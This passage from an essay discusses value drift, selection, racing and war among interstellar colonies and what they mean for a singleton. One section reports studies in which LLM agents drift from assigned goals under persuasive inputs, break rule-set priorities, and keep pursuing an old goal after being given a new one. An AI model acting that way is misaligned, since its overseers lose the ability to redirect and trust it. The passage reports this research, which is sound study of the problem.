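Smith applied this idea to starships in the Interstellar Research Group's newsletter *Have Starship, Will Travel* (2024). A ship that carries many generations would have a small, closed ecosystem, so its crew would have to limit births strictly for centuries. He expects most pressure for change to come from new ideas among the crew, because the ship's stable environment would cause few upheavals. These conditions would end on arrival. Settlers on a planet would be safer if they had large families and spread out, and they would need to experiment with food and farming instead of following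 fixed routines. Smith suggests that the ship's last generations teach their children the values they would need as settlers, perhaps by sending them on expeditions across artificial ice landscapes on the ship's hull.

He also thinks some of the crew might prefer to stay on board. The result would be two societies around the same star, one that restricted births and another that encouraged them. Messages between them might take seconds or minutes, so they would have diverged without any interstellar delay.

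Societies with different norms can still share the same ultimate aims. Limiting births on a ship and encouraging them on a planet could both serve survival. The two societies' ultimate aims would differ only if they came to value their norms for their own sake, as when planet-dwellers went on wanting large families after they no longer needed them. Smith set out to learn whether human culture is flexible enough for such a voyage, and he concludes that it probably is. That is encouraging for the colonists' survival but less so for the unity of a singleton, since a culture that adapts easily can also change a great deal over time.

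### Cultural drift between the stars

Cultures also change without any pressure from their surroundings. In *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge studied how this might affect interstellar colonization. He used "cultural drift" to mean random change, which he thought likely in parts of a culture that have little practical value to the society's members. Interest in founding colonies may well be one of them. In a later essay, *Religion for a Galactic Civilization 2.0*, he argues that people can gain wealth or power sooner by competing with their neighbours than by sending ships to other stars. A society would therefore need some motive beyond ordinary self-interest to found colonies, such as a religion, and could easily lose that motive.

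In the simulation, civilizations subject to drift expanded more slowly than models without drift predict. They had very irregular shapes, and large ones left habitable worlds near home unsettled. Bainbridge concluded that the galaxy could contain many civilizations of limited size.

A simple example, which is not Bainbridge's own model, shows how drift can produce such gaps. Suppose the first world's interest in colonization is 3. Each new colony inherits its parent's level, plus or minus one with equal probability, and a colony at zero founds no others. After nine successive foundings, about a third of all lines of descent have died out. Some end close to home, and the stars beyond them stay empty until settlers arrive from another direction.

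The number of foundings could be very large. Bainbridge's essay considers ships that travel at a thousandth of the speed of light between worlds 25 light-years apart, with 1,000 years of development at each stop. At this pace, a civilization could cross the galaxy in some 4,000 steps, taking about 100 million years. If each founding had a 99.9% chance of passing on the founders' purpose, the purpose would have less than a 2% chance of surviving all 4,000. Bainbridge hoped that a "Cosmic Order", a demanding religion devoted to spaceflight, could keep a society expanding "without permitting divergence from its great plan".

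His simulation shows only that drift could limit a civilization. The result depends on colonization having little practical value, which might not hold for a society that needed more energy or feared its neighbours. It also concerns drift in how much colonies want to expand. Colonies that lose interest are no threat to anyone, while those whose interest grows would found more colonies and pass that interest on to them.

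Machines might also be subject to cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that minds made in our image would get their norms and values from a culture, as humans do. He worries that today's global culture has too little selection and variety to keep bad norms from persisting, and the same could be true of a culture of digital minds. He sees no reason why their natural rate of drift would be lower than ours if they inherited the human mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for people who bring change about. Human control might, for a time, stop them from forming their own cultures.

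Hanson expects selection to be much stronger among digital minds. They could multiply faster than their economy grew, so wages would fall to subsistence and badly adapted cultures could fail. He is unsure how much their cultures would vary. Easy communication would push them towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the transition to digital life differently. Slow communication between stars would presumably preserve more variety than he expects on one planet.

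Digital minds would also change faster. Hanson thinks their economy might double every few months. If it doubled every three months, it would double 34 times while a message travelled to the nearest star and a reply came back. At a more human rate of one doubling every 20 years, 34 doublings would take 680 years. If culture changed in step with the economy, then by the time a colony there received the home government's reply to a report, it would be as far removed from the society that sent the report as we are from the fourteenth century.

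This argument assumes societies much like human ones, as does Wright and colleagues' case against a single interstellar culture. It has little bearing on a colony run by one machine, or on minds designed to dislike changes to their values. A reader commenting on the essay also points out that an AI might refuse to build an improved version of itself if it could not make sure the new version would share its goals. Such an AI would avoid one source of drift, though it might fall behind others that took the risk.

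### A simple model of drift and correction

A simple model can illustrate the role of delay, although nobody knows how to measure a civilization's values with one number. In the model, a colony's values are a point on a line that moves by a random step each year. The steps average zero and have standard deviation *σ*. Two colonies start at the same point and take independent steps. After *t* years, the variance of each colony's position is *σ*²*t*. Because the steps are independent, the variances add, and the expected squared gap between the colonies is 2*σ*²*t*. The typical gap is the square root of this, so it doubles when the elapsed time quadruples.

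Suppose something at each colony pulls its values back towards the starting point, closing a small fraction *θ* of the distance each year. Random steps add *σ*² to a colony's variance each year, while the pull removes a fraction of about 2*θ* of the existing variance. The two effects balance when the variance is *σ*²/(2*θ*), so the expected squared gap between two colonies levels off near *σ*²/*θ*. The table gives the typical gap when *σ* is 1.

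| Years since separation | No pull | Pull of 0.1% a year | Pull of 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 29 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 32 | 10 |

Even a weak pull on what a colony wants produces a very large change over a million years. The colony's distance from home does not affect the pull, because it acts at the colony itself.

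Correction from home works less well the farther a colony is from home. Suppose a colony has no local pull, but continually reports its values and adopts whatever correction comes back. Each correction cancels the drift up to the time of the report, but not the drift during the round-trip delay *T*, so the colony's typical distance from the original values is *σ*√*T*. With *σ* at 1, this is about 3 at the nearest star and 450 on the far side of the Milky Way. With a local pull of 1% a year instead, the typical distance is about 7 everywhere. Correction from home therefore works better than this local pull for colonies within 25 light-years, and worse for colonies farther away.

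A home government could do harm by correcting the colony too quickly. If it ignores corrections already on their way, it will correct the same error repeatedly, and the colony will overshoot. A standard result about delayed feedback is that the swings grow without limit if the government tries to remove more than about 1.57/*T* of the reported error each year. This limit is about 18% a year for the nearest star and less than a thousandth of 1% a year for the far side of the galaxy.

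The model probably exaggerates how far colonies would drift from one another, because it assumes that their steps are independent. Colonies with the same design and history may change in similar ways. If the correlation between their steps is 0.9, the expected squared gap is only a tenth as large, though each colony moves just as far from the founders' values. On the other hand, the model treats the pull toward those values as permanent. A colony returns to them only if it still wants to, even if it has preserved a copy of them. If learning or cultural change weakens the pull, the gap can start to grow again.

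### Drift in today's AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found something like the levelling-off in the model. They measured how much several language models' next-word probabilities differed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, over conversations of about ten turns. The difference moved up and down around a fairly steady level rather than continuing to grow. Reminders of the original goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for one model.

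Dongre and colleagues also found that large differences tended to shrink on the next turn, which they interpret as a restoring force. But the same pattern would appear if the scores were random noise around a fixed average, and the conversations were far too short to reveal slow drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents under more pressure. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails from colleagues and investors that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. Scores ranged from 0 for no drift to 1 for the greatest possible drift. When the instructions simply stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agents that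 this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

In another test, the agents had to pursue profits for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, then switch back. Arike and colleagues were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which a system comes to treat a means as a permanent end. Planet-dwellers would undergo the same change if they went on wanting large families after the need had passed. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest, showed almost no drift after 64.

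To find the cause, they also replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead used examples of the agent giving nonsensical replies, drift rose again. The agents seemed to be imitating their own past behaviour, though many of the statistical results were too weak to be sure. This fits Yudkowsky's objection quite well, since what happened during the gap mattered much more than its length.

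Menon and colleagues repeated the stock-market test on newer models. Apart from small fluctuations, these did not drift in 30 rounds under pressure. But several began to drift when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In another experiment, the researchers changed an agent's official goal after 15 rounds. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually kept pursuing the old one. A colony with a long history of its own might likewise keep pursuing its old goals after its home government sent new instructions.

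These experiments are weak evidence about a singleton that works to stabilize its colonies. The stock-trading agents received their goals in written instructions, and the researchers did not test goals instilled by training. Nobody regularly checked the agents against a stored original and corrected any drift. The newer models' success under direct pressure suggests that ordinary improvements in AI can remove some kinds of drift. Their failures after taking over from a bad predecessor suggest that a colony may need to protect its records as much as its minds.

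The direction of drift matters as well as its size. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, with a rule that favoured one value over another and code comments that argued against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini was breaking it every time by the ninth task, but agents were much less likely to abandon rules that protected security. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly towards values they already hold strongly. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, drifting away from privacy when comments stressed the usefulness of personal data.

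If this pattern holds more widely, colonies with the same design would tend to drift in the same direction under the same pressures. They could all abandon the founders' instructions and still agree with one another. Colonies with different designs or under different pressures would be more likely to drift apart.

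## Selection among colonies and the race at the frontier

Colonies can become different without competing. A colony might change its language, religion and view of the founders' instructions, and still found as many daughter colonies as its neighbours. Competition between groups can reshape a civilization only if its colonies differ in something that affects how many daughters they found, if daughters resemble their parents in that respect, and if the process continues for enough generations. A generation here runs from the founding of a colony to the founding of its daughters. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson sets nearly the same conditions for applying evolutionary theory to space colonists: enough variety in their "personalities", meaning their goals and habits of behaviour, enough stability in those personalities over time, and enough generations of colonization.

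### When differences become competition

Suppose half of a civilization's colonies are keen to expand and half are reluctant, and a keen colony founds 10% more daughter colonies than a reluctant one. While empty systems are plentiful, the ratio of keen to reluctant colonies grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Keen colonies then make up 72% of the total after ten generations and 99% after fifty.

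This depends on inheritance. If a daughter's keenness had nothing to do with its parent's, the split would return to half and half at every founding. The keen share levels off at about 90% if one daughter in a hundred differs from its parent, and at about 59% if one in ten does. Value drift therefore supplies the differences that selection needs but also keeps undoing the results.

Selection also needs time. Assadi suggests that in recent history, technology has changed too fast for the institutions best suited to any one level of technology to take over. If technical progress eventually stops, the same institutions may remain advantageous long enough to spread everywhere.

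This can happen even if the colonies never fight or meet. The reluctant colonies in the example keep everything they already hold. But the number of empty systems is finite, and keen colonies settle most of them first, so the reluctant colonies' descendants end up with a small share of the whole.

Widespread reluctance to expand may not stop the process either. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) adapts Landis's older model, in which some colonies send out settlers and others never do. Expansion in that model can halt when colonies that never send settlers surround all those that do. The 2011 version gives every colony a small chance of switching behavior. With the other settings unchanged, a few colonies on the outer shell eventually start sending out settlers, and a new wave spreads from them. According to the paper, a model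 this simple cannot capture galactic colonization. Still, a singleton that had persuaded nearly all its colonies to stop expanding would face a similar problem, because one colony on the rim could restart the expansion.

### Hanson's model of the leading edge

Hanson's 1998 paper on burning the cosmic commons describes the race that Bostrom thought no singleton would allow and works out how it would affect colonists at the frontier (the outer edge of the expansion, where unclaimed resources remain). Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can mutate, and that colonies are free to act on them. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each one goes to whoever lands first. He thinks enforcement would be especially hard when claimants arrive at a large fraction of the speed of light. To simplify the mathematics, he treats technology as fixed and, at first,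 all systems as alike.

A "seed" is whatever lands at a new system and grows into a colony. The colony builds up resources for a while and then launches seeds of its own, many of which fail on the way. Let *R* be the resources available for launching seeds, *C* the cost of each seed, and *A* the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the journey, on average. Then the number of surviving seeds per colony is

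*G* = *R*/(*C* × *A*).

*R*/*C* is the number of seeds the colony has the resources to make, and dividing by *A* allows for losses. *R* is larger if the colony waits longer, and *A* is larger if the seeds fly farther. If each generation advances a distance *x* and takes a time *T* from landing to landing, the frontier moves at speed *x*/*T*. Hanson defines the leading edge by the greatest value of *x*/*T* for which *G* is at least 1.

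The numbers below, which are not Hanson's, show the trade-off. Seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail every five light-years. The colony spends most of its first century building an industry, then grows very fast, then slows as it uses up the best local resources.

| Wait before launch | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives on average | Flight time | Speed of advance (*x*/*T*) |
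| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 1 thousand | 50 light-years | 100 years | 0.25*c* |
| 150 years | 1 million | 100 light-years | 200 years | 0.29*c* |
| 250 years | 1 billion | 150 light-years | 300 years | 0.27*c* |
| 600 years | 1 trillion | 200 light-years | 400 years | 0.20*c* |

A lineage advances fastest if it launches after 150 years. If it launches earlier, it has too few seeds for a long flight and has to stop and rebuild more often, while waiting much longer adds only a little distance. Hanson proves that if seeds fail at a constant rate per light-year, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until local growth has begun to slow. He infers that colonists with these preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth there slowed.

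On average, only one seed from each colony at the leading edge survives. If two survived, some lineage could aim a bit farther out or launch a bit sooner, losing more seeds but still replacing itself, and it would pull ahead of the others. Lineages keep gaining speed in this way until an average of one seed per colony survives, because with fewer than one the lineage would die out. When seeds fail independently, about 37% of colonies have no surviving daughter and others have several.

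The same reasoning makes sturdy seeds extremely valuable. In the example, each five light-years of travel destroys half of the seeds still flying. A journey of 200 light-years has 40 such stretches, so about a trillion seeds must set out for one to arrive. If a better shield doubles the distance over which half are lost, the journey has 20 stretches, and a million seeds are enough. Another doubling leaves ten stretches, so a thousand are enough. Hanson generalizes that at the leading edge, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million that penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that penetrate four times as far. For the 200-light-year journey, colonists would use up to a million times the resources per seed to get the first improvement.

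Colonists under this kind of pressure would use every resource that helped them launch quickly and ignore the rest. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Most colonists who fell behind would try to catch up rather than settle down and build something lasting. "Burning the cosmic commons" means using resources that could have supported a civilization for a very long time to advance slightly faster.

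Simulations in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) suggest that such behaviour succeeds only if moving on is easy. Each civilization in a synthetic Milky Way had a randomly chosen strategy, ranging from "mutualist" (slow growth within local limits) to "parasitic" (fast growth and quick departure). Mutualists did better when travel between stars was slow, much as careful breeders do on remote islands, but parasites eventually won when travel was fast enough. Reaching that speed takes so much energy per ton that the paper predicts mutualists will dominate the galaxy. That prediction depends on the paper's assumptions about future propulsion, but the ease of moving on does matter, because a colony that cannot leave has to live with whatever it does to its home.

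The most serious omission Hanson acknowledges in his model is slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who might live on resources the first wave rejected. If a second wave starts from the same place at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, it covers less than half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. But it may find most of the starlight and stellar matter there unused.

The model's larger limitation for the fragmentation argument is that it assumes independent colonies with varied values from the start. It describes what happens after central control has failed but gives no reason to expect that failure.

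### Life at the edge and behind it

Hanson's 2008 essay describes the lives of such colonists a million years from now. He sees at least a 5% chance that its assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

At the edge, colonists choose similar systems, stay for similar periods and launch similar seeds, because slower lineages have fallen behind. The frontier could become quite uniform without any government, but it would not be a singleton, since each lineage would want the next system for itself. Colonists would devote little to luxuries and would ignore what happened to a system after their seeds had left. Hanson compares their lives to those of wild animals and subsistence farmers, though he thinks the colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their lives.

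Most lineages gradually fall behind through bad luck. They arrive to find the best systems taken and have to spend more on watching rivals, manoeuvring and defence, which slows them further. If competition has been intense, the survivors will be those whose ancestors never gave up, so Hanson expects them to gamble, trading a medium speed for a chance of a very high one, even at the risk of a very low one.

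Regions far behind the edge could be quite different. A lineage can occasionally leave a few settlers in a system that its seeds have stripped and still stay competitive, because this takes very few resources. Those settlers could build up the system and refill the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed system is much easier to hold than to conquer, so later arrivals could not displace them. A region's character would then depend for a long time on which passing colonists left people behind and what those people wanted. Selection works only weakly against leaving settlers, and Hanson thinks the settlers' behaviour might be somewhat arbitrary. Most of the settled volume eventually lies in such regions, so what passing colonists do with the last resources of each system could matter more than anything they do at the edge.

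According to the essay, a central authority can prevent the race while the home system is growing and innovating quickly, because it can send richer, more advanced ships to overrun any colonists who break the rules. As growth slows, later ships are no better than earlier ones and can't catch up. Once enough varied colonists are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home no longer affect them. But if a strong government kept nearly all colonists to one standard personality, that personality would determine how colonization went, and the expansion could even stay slow.

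Together with the 1998 result about waiting, this makes a singleton harder to maintain. Colonists who care only about the race would leave when growth at home slows, just as the government starts to lose its ability to punish them.

### How much a patient colonist loses

Anyone who wants to use resources for something other than racing seems to have no hope of winning. Assadi includes a version of this race among his examples of an evolutionary future, in which agents who want anything from space besides copies of themselves gradually lose out, and their other goals disappear like unused organs.

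Assadi traces a good reply to the researcher Carl Shulman in 2012. Colonists who want to fill the universe with happy people can imitate colonists who only want to expand for as long as there is territory to claim, and pursue their own goal afterwards. Their probes would have to carry instructions for doing so, but any probe needs a huge store of star maps, engineering knowledge and software. A few more instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, when the rival's probes had gone ten billion light-years, the patient group's would be 0.01 light-years behind, a gap much smaller than the random delays caused by dust or by uneven distances between stars.

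The causal horizon limits how far settlers can go, so the race ends before a very small handicap has time to matter, though even that handicap would eventually decide the race in an endless universe full of empty galaxies. The patient group could also stop burning resources as the last galaxies filled up, since burning more would gain it little.

Simple geometry, which isn't part of Shulman's argument, gives a rough idea of how large a handicap would matter. Two groups start a distance *d* apart and expand in all directions, and neither can cross the other's territory. At equal speeds they divide space in half. If one is slower by a small fraction *h*, the faster group gets slightly ahead along the border and begins to wrap around the slower one. While the slower front advances one light-year, the faster front covers 1/(1 − *h*) light-years along the border, and by Pythagoras about √(2*h*)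 of this is sideways movement. Far from the start, at a distance *r*, these sideways steps have turned the border through an angle of about

*θ* = √(2*h*) × ln(*r*√(2*h*)/*d*),

measured in radians. The slower group then holds a share (1 − sin *θ*)/2 of the systems at that distance. The table takes *d* as 10 light-years and *r* as 10 billion.

| Speed handicap | Distance lost over 10 billion light-years | Slower group's share at that distance |
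| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light-years | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million light-years | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million light-years | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 million light-years | None |

With a handicap of 1%, the faster group surrounds the slower one after four to five million light-years, and the slower group gets nothing beyond that distance. A handicap of one in a million hardly matters. Shulman's conclusion would therefore hold even if he had underestimated the burden of the extra instructions by a factor of a million.

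The patient group does well only if it spends very little on its own citizens along the way. Take the colony from the earlier example that launches a million seeds. If it spends half its resources on its citizens, it launches 500,000, which have to aim for systems about 95 light-years away instead of 100. Its lineage then advances about 2% more slowly, and a faster rival would enclose it. If it spends only 1%, its lineage advances about 0.03% more slowly, which over ten billion light-years would still cut its share from half to about 30%.

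Hanson accepted the argument on roughly those terms. He replied that a group holding a large part of the frontier at the start can keep a large part of whatever is left unburned, provided it competes as hard as everyone else until it has fallen too far behind to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Such patience may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Human colonists would have to wait longer than any institution has lasted, and each generation would have to live as poorly as its rivals for the sake of people in other galaxies.

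Another critic of Shulman's argument doubted that the goals would stay fixed. A mutant lineage that dropped the payload, or stopped caring about it, might do slightly better at the front. According to the table, a mutant that saved only one part in a trillion would gain practically nothing, so the dangerous mutants would be those whose changed behaviour gained them a thousandth or more. The same critic thought that if holding a system took a lot of resources, every group would have to put everything it had into attack and defence, leaving nothing for happiness.

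Research on self-replicating probes has considered an extreme kind of mutant that preys on its relatives. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) treats the risk as fairly small, because designers could protect probes against mutation at least as well as evolution protects organisms, and a predator with the same top speed as its prey would rarely catch probes that keep moving outwards. Two later papers use the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which predator growth depends on the number of prey and prey losses depend on the number of predators. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), large numbers of prey survive throughout the galaxy, but the outcome depends sensitively on birth rates, death rates and movement between stars. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating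 Probes*, find instead that the mutants drive the original probes extinct and spread in their place.

These papers try to explain why we see no alien probes, so they focus mainly on the total number. For a singleton, it matters more whose probes they are. In Chen and colleagues' model, the galaxy ends up nearly as full as before, but with machines that no longer serve anyone's original purpose. The result assumes that such a mutant arises and can reproduce, which good error correction is meant to prevent.

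A different problem arises if some colonists are what writers on this subject sometimes call "locusts", agents who value growth and consumption for their own sake. Two groups that each hope to use the galaxies for something else would both gain from an agreement to travel more slowly and waste less, if they could enforce it. Locusts would have no reason to agree, because they want to burn the resources. Patient colonists could match the locusts' speed only by burning what they had hoped to keep. If wrecking each galaxy made the next journey 1% faster, they would have to choose between wrecking their own galaxies and being enclosed. Nobody yet knows how much burning would help, which depends on physics and engineering. If any competent group can get close to a fixed maximum speed, locusts have little advantage.

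The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that selection favours patience, because those who care what happens in a thousand years will save, invest and plan for it. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, agrees that patient altruists might not disappear, but doubts that they would outcompete patient egoists. Companies, armies and rich families also plan ahead, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has reason to care about the distant future. Tomasik expects altruism to survive as a minority value. This seems reasonable, since the argument from patience shows that a patient group can keep its initial share but not how it could gain more.

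### Whether competition would bring back cooperation

A singleton has no rivals to outcompete it if it decays, but fragmentation would create some. Colonies whose members worked well together should found more daughter colonies, just as the more cooperative colony in the opening example left more descendants. This selection would offset decay inside each colony only if it happened fast enough.

Call a colony "sound" if its members mostly cooperate, and suppose that it founds 1 + *b* daughters for every one founded by a corrupt colony. Let *c* be the chance that a sound colony becomes corrupt before it launches its seeds. If corrupt colonies never recover, sound colonies persist in the long run only if

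(1 + *b*)(1 − *c*) > 1.

If sound colonies have a 10% advantage, the chance of corruption must stay below about 9% per generation. With 150 years between landing and launch, as in the earlier example, more than nine in ten colonies would have to remain well run for that whole period. If soundness doubles the number of daughter colonies, even a 49% chance of corruption is tolerable. A society of very fast minds would find it harder to stay below these limits, because it would go through far more internal politics between launches.

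The number of generations matters too. If a tenth of colonies are sound at the start, none of those decay, and each founds twice as many daughter colonies as the others do, sound colonies make up 47% of the total after three generations and 93% after seven. If they found only 10% more daughters, they need 24 generations to become a majority. A lineage that crosses the Milky Way in steps of 100 light-years founds about 1,000 colonies in a row, far more than either case requires.

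A fast expansion need not proceed in small steps. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a star-spanning civilization could launch a project to colonize the whole reachable universe relatively easily. If the home system launched every probe itself, all colonies would belong to the first generation, and there would be no line of descent for selection to act on. Hanson's frontier requires colonies that launch further colonies. His 2008 essay assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so seeds cover long distances fastest by stopping often. Much of the disagreement about selection in space therefore depends on how far a seed can fly before it fails. Long flights weaken competition between colonies, so competition can no longer keep them in good order.

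Even with many generations, selection would act mostly at the frontier. Behind it there are few empty systems, and defence dominance would let a badly run colony stay that way for a very long time, with no rival replacing it unless it collapsed. A settled interior would decay much as large empires do in Hanson's account of history, except that each colony would decay separately.

Competition at the frontier might favour groups of colonies that cooperate. Hanson suggests that a very intense race could produce "threads", lines of related colonies that stretch from the interior out to the edge. Members of a thread would keep outsiders and predators away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. They would therefore avoid most of the losses from congestion, and the best-run threads would slowly take over more of the frontier. Because of the delays between its members, a thread would need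 rules that worked without much discussion. It would unite several colonies, but far fewer than the original singleton did.

The cooperation that came back might also be narrower than the founders intended. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep cooperating with one another under competition because it helps them succeed. He is much less confident about compassion for those with nothing to offer in return, such as animals or simple digital minds. A thread that treated its members fairly but used everyone else as raw material could do very well.

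Hanson's broader writing on culture helps explain why he worries about unity as well as competition. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes his view that selection between cultures does more than selection within them to keep cultures well adapted. *On Evolved Values*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that if evolution continues, our far-future descendants will mainly value reproduction. The only escape it identifies is a strong government over the whole civilization that nearly stops change, and it warns that such a civilization might slowly rot while clinging to its old values.

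That choice may be less stark, since policing can hold back some kinds of decay without competition, as in the merged group of 200. But a government would usually be late to notice decay in its far colonies.

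## Whether rival colonies would fight, and what one rogue colony could do

Selection at the frontier needs no violence, but the philosopher Phil Torres thinks colonies would fight as well. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), an essay for the magazine Nautilus that summarises a longer paper, Torres argues that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. The argument runs roughly as follows:

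1. Colonies become different species with different cultures, partly through natural selection but mostly because people redesign their own bodies and minds.
2. They stop trusting one another. Beings with different minds struggle to read one another's intentions, and some may doubt that the others are conscious at all.
3. No government can keep the peace between them, because its police would arrive decades or millennia too late.
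4. Threats of retaliation fail too. Among billions of species, a victim might never learn who had attacked it, and new weapons might leave it unable to strike back.
5. Each colony therefore has to fear a first strike, and even a peaceful one may decide to strike first.

Torres concludes that conflict would be extremely difficult to avoid. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes a weaker version of this conclusion, that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, from a stronger one, that such a war is likely. He finds the stronger version less persuasive.

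The astronomer Milan Ćirković attacked Torres's argument in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He accepts that colonies would become more diverse, but replies that people who can redesign themselves would also diversify on Earth, where enemies could reach one another far more easily. Anyone who fears diversity in space should therefore want to suppress it at home, a conclusion he finds repugnant. This parallel doesn't help a singleton much, because a government on Earth can send police within hours and a singleton couldn't reach distant colonies that quickly.

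### The security dilemma between stars

Torres relies on what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One state arms purely to defend itself. Its neighbour can't be sure of that, so it arms too, and the first state concludes that it was right to worry. Two peaceful states can come close to war this way.

Distance makes this worse. Suppose colonies A and B are ten light-years apart, and A sees B finish one giant laser. That light is already ten years old, and anything A sends in response will take at least ten more years to arrive, so A has to plan for what B may own 20 years after finishing the laser. If B's industry can double every three years, that could be about a hundred lasers. B has to make the same allowance for A. A could ask what the laser is for, but the answer would take 20 years to arrive and might be a lie.

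Better telescopes would not settle whether a colony was preparing for war, because it could do so without building anything that looked hostile. Millidge (2025), an AI researcher, points out in an essay on war between galaxies that the laser arrays a civilization might build to transmit power would also make excellent weapons.

Whether fear leads to war depends on how reliable a first strike would be. Suppose a colony believes there is a 5% chance that its neighbour will one day destroy it. A first strike would remove this danger if it succeeded but bring a fatal reply if it failed. Even if the colony cares only about its own survival, striking first is safer than waiting only if the strike is more than 95% likely to succeed. A neighbour with well-hidden reserves can keep the odds of success below that. But if first strikes nearly always work, each colony has more reason to fear the other.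 Each knows that the other is making the same calculation, so each has to raise its estimate of the danger above 5%, which makes both more likely to strike.

Danaher adds that people who treat remote possibilities as reasons for drastic action are the most likely to attack pre-emptively. He suggests, not entirely seriously, that preventing this reasoning might do more for peace than delaying space travel.

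### Whether colonies would have a reason to fight

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed three causes of violence among people without a government: competition for scarce goods, fear of attack, and the wish for a fearsome reputation. Ćirković objects that these are the motives of biological humans. Natural selection gave our ancestors aggression, attachment to territory and favouritism toward kin. He expects minds that run as software, and can easily copy themselves, to lose these traits. He grants that they might still have conflicting goals, but he thinks those who predict war must show that such goals would lead to it.

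His objection works best against violence for the sake of reputation. Neither fear nor competition requires inherited aggression. A perfectly calm machine could carry out the calculation about the 5% risk, and the two identical machines in the earlier example compete because each wants every star. If the race at the frontier went on long enough, selection might also restore some of the drives that software minds had lost.

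Ćirković argues more convincingly that colonies would have little reason to plunder each other. Even if colonists had settled 99% of the galaxy's stars, a billion or more undefended ones would remain to take instead. An invader might also gain nothing, because desperate defenders could destroy everything of value in their system except the star. Missionaries would have little use for warships either, since they could spread their beliefs by radio with a tiny fraction of the resources.

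Danaher thinks isolation would make war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to quarrel about. He asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This seems right for self-sufficient colonies deep inside settled space, but less convincing for colonies that want the same empty systems or have weapons that can cross 200 light-years.

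### Government at a distance

Hobbes's remedy for mutual fear was the Leviathan, a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke the peace. Torres asks what use a state would be if its police took three weeks to respond to a robbery. Ships travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach even the star Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years away.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that colonizing even the Solar System would create severe dangers. Colonies might fight Earth or one another over resources, and some could turn asteroids into weapons by changing their orbits. According to a review in The Space Review, he derives his predictions from 12 general propositions about geopolitics and puts space settlement in the same category of threat as nuclear war. Perkovich (2022), in *Review of Dark Skies*, quotes Deudney's advice that "for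 the foreseeable future, our best strategy is to stay home".

Deudney also describes how a singleton would end, though he does not use the word. In a passage quoted in Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022), he writes that once humanity expands into the Solar System, a world government "ceases to be a universal government and becomes one of many world governments". It would then need an army to defend itagainst its neighbours, and Deudney fears that this pressure could turn even a free government into a tyranny.

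Crawford, a planetary scientist, agrees that an ungoverned expansion would be dangerous, but he thinks a federation could prevent the danger. Each new colony would belong to the federation from its founding, run its local affairs, and leave disputes with other colonies to the common government. He points out that the United States added 37 states to the original 13 in this way, and that none of them became a dictatorship. The Solar System is small enough for such an arrangement, since a message from Earth to Pluto takes about five hours, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

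This is a good answer to Deudney's worry about distance within the Solar System, but it does not extend to the stars. If the slowest message in the early United States took three weeks, a message to the nearest star would take more than 70 times as long. Secession is another difficulty. Crawford blames the American Civil War on a conflict over slavery that the founders could not have settled in 1787, and he believes the federal system prevented many other wars between the states. But the Union ended the secession by sending armies that could reach the rebels in days or weeks. An interstellar federation could do the same only if it could conquer a distant star system.

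Torres's claim about government therefore holds for sudden attacks between colonies, which a distant capital cannot stop, but the capital might still shape the colonies' laws and habits over centuries. An enforcer that travelled with the colonists, such as the proposed "nightwatchman", a superintelligence carried by every probe, would not be too far away to intervene.

### What favours the attacker and the defender

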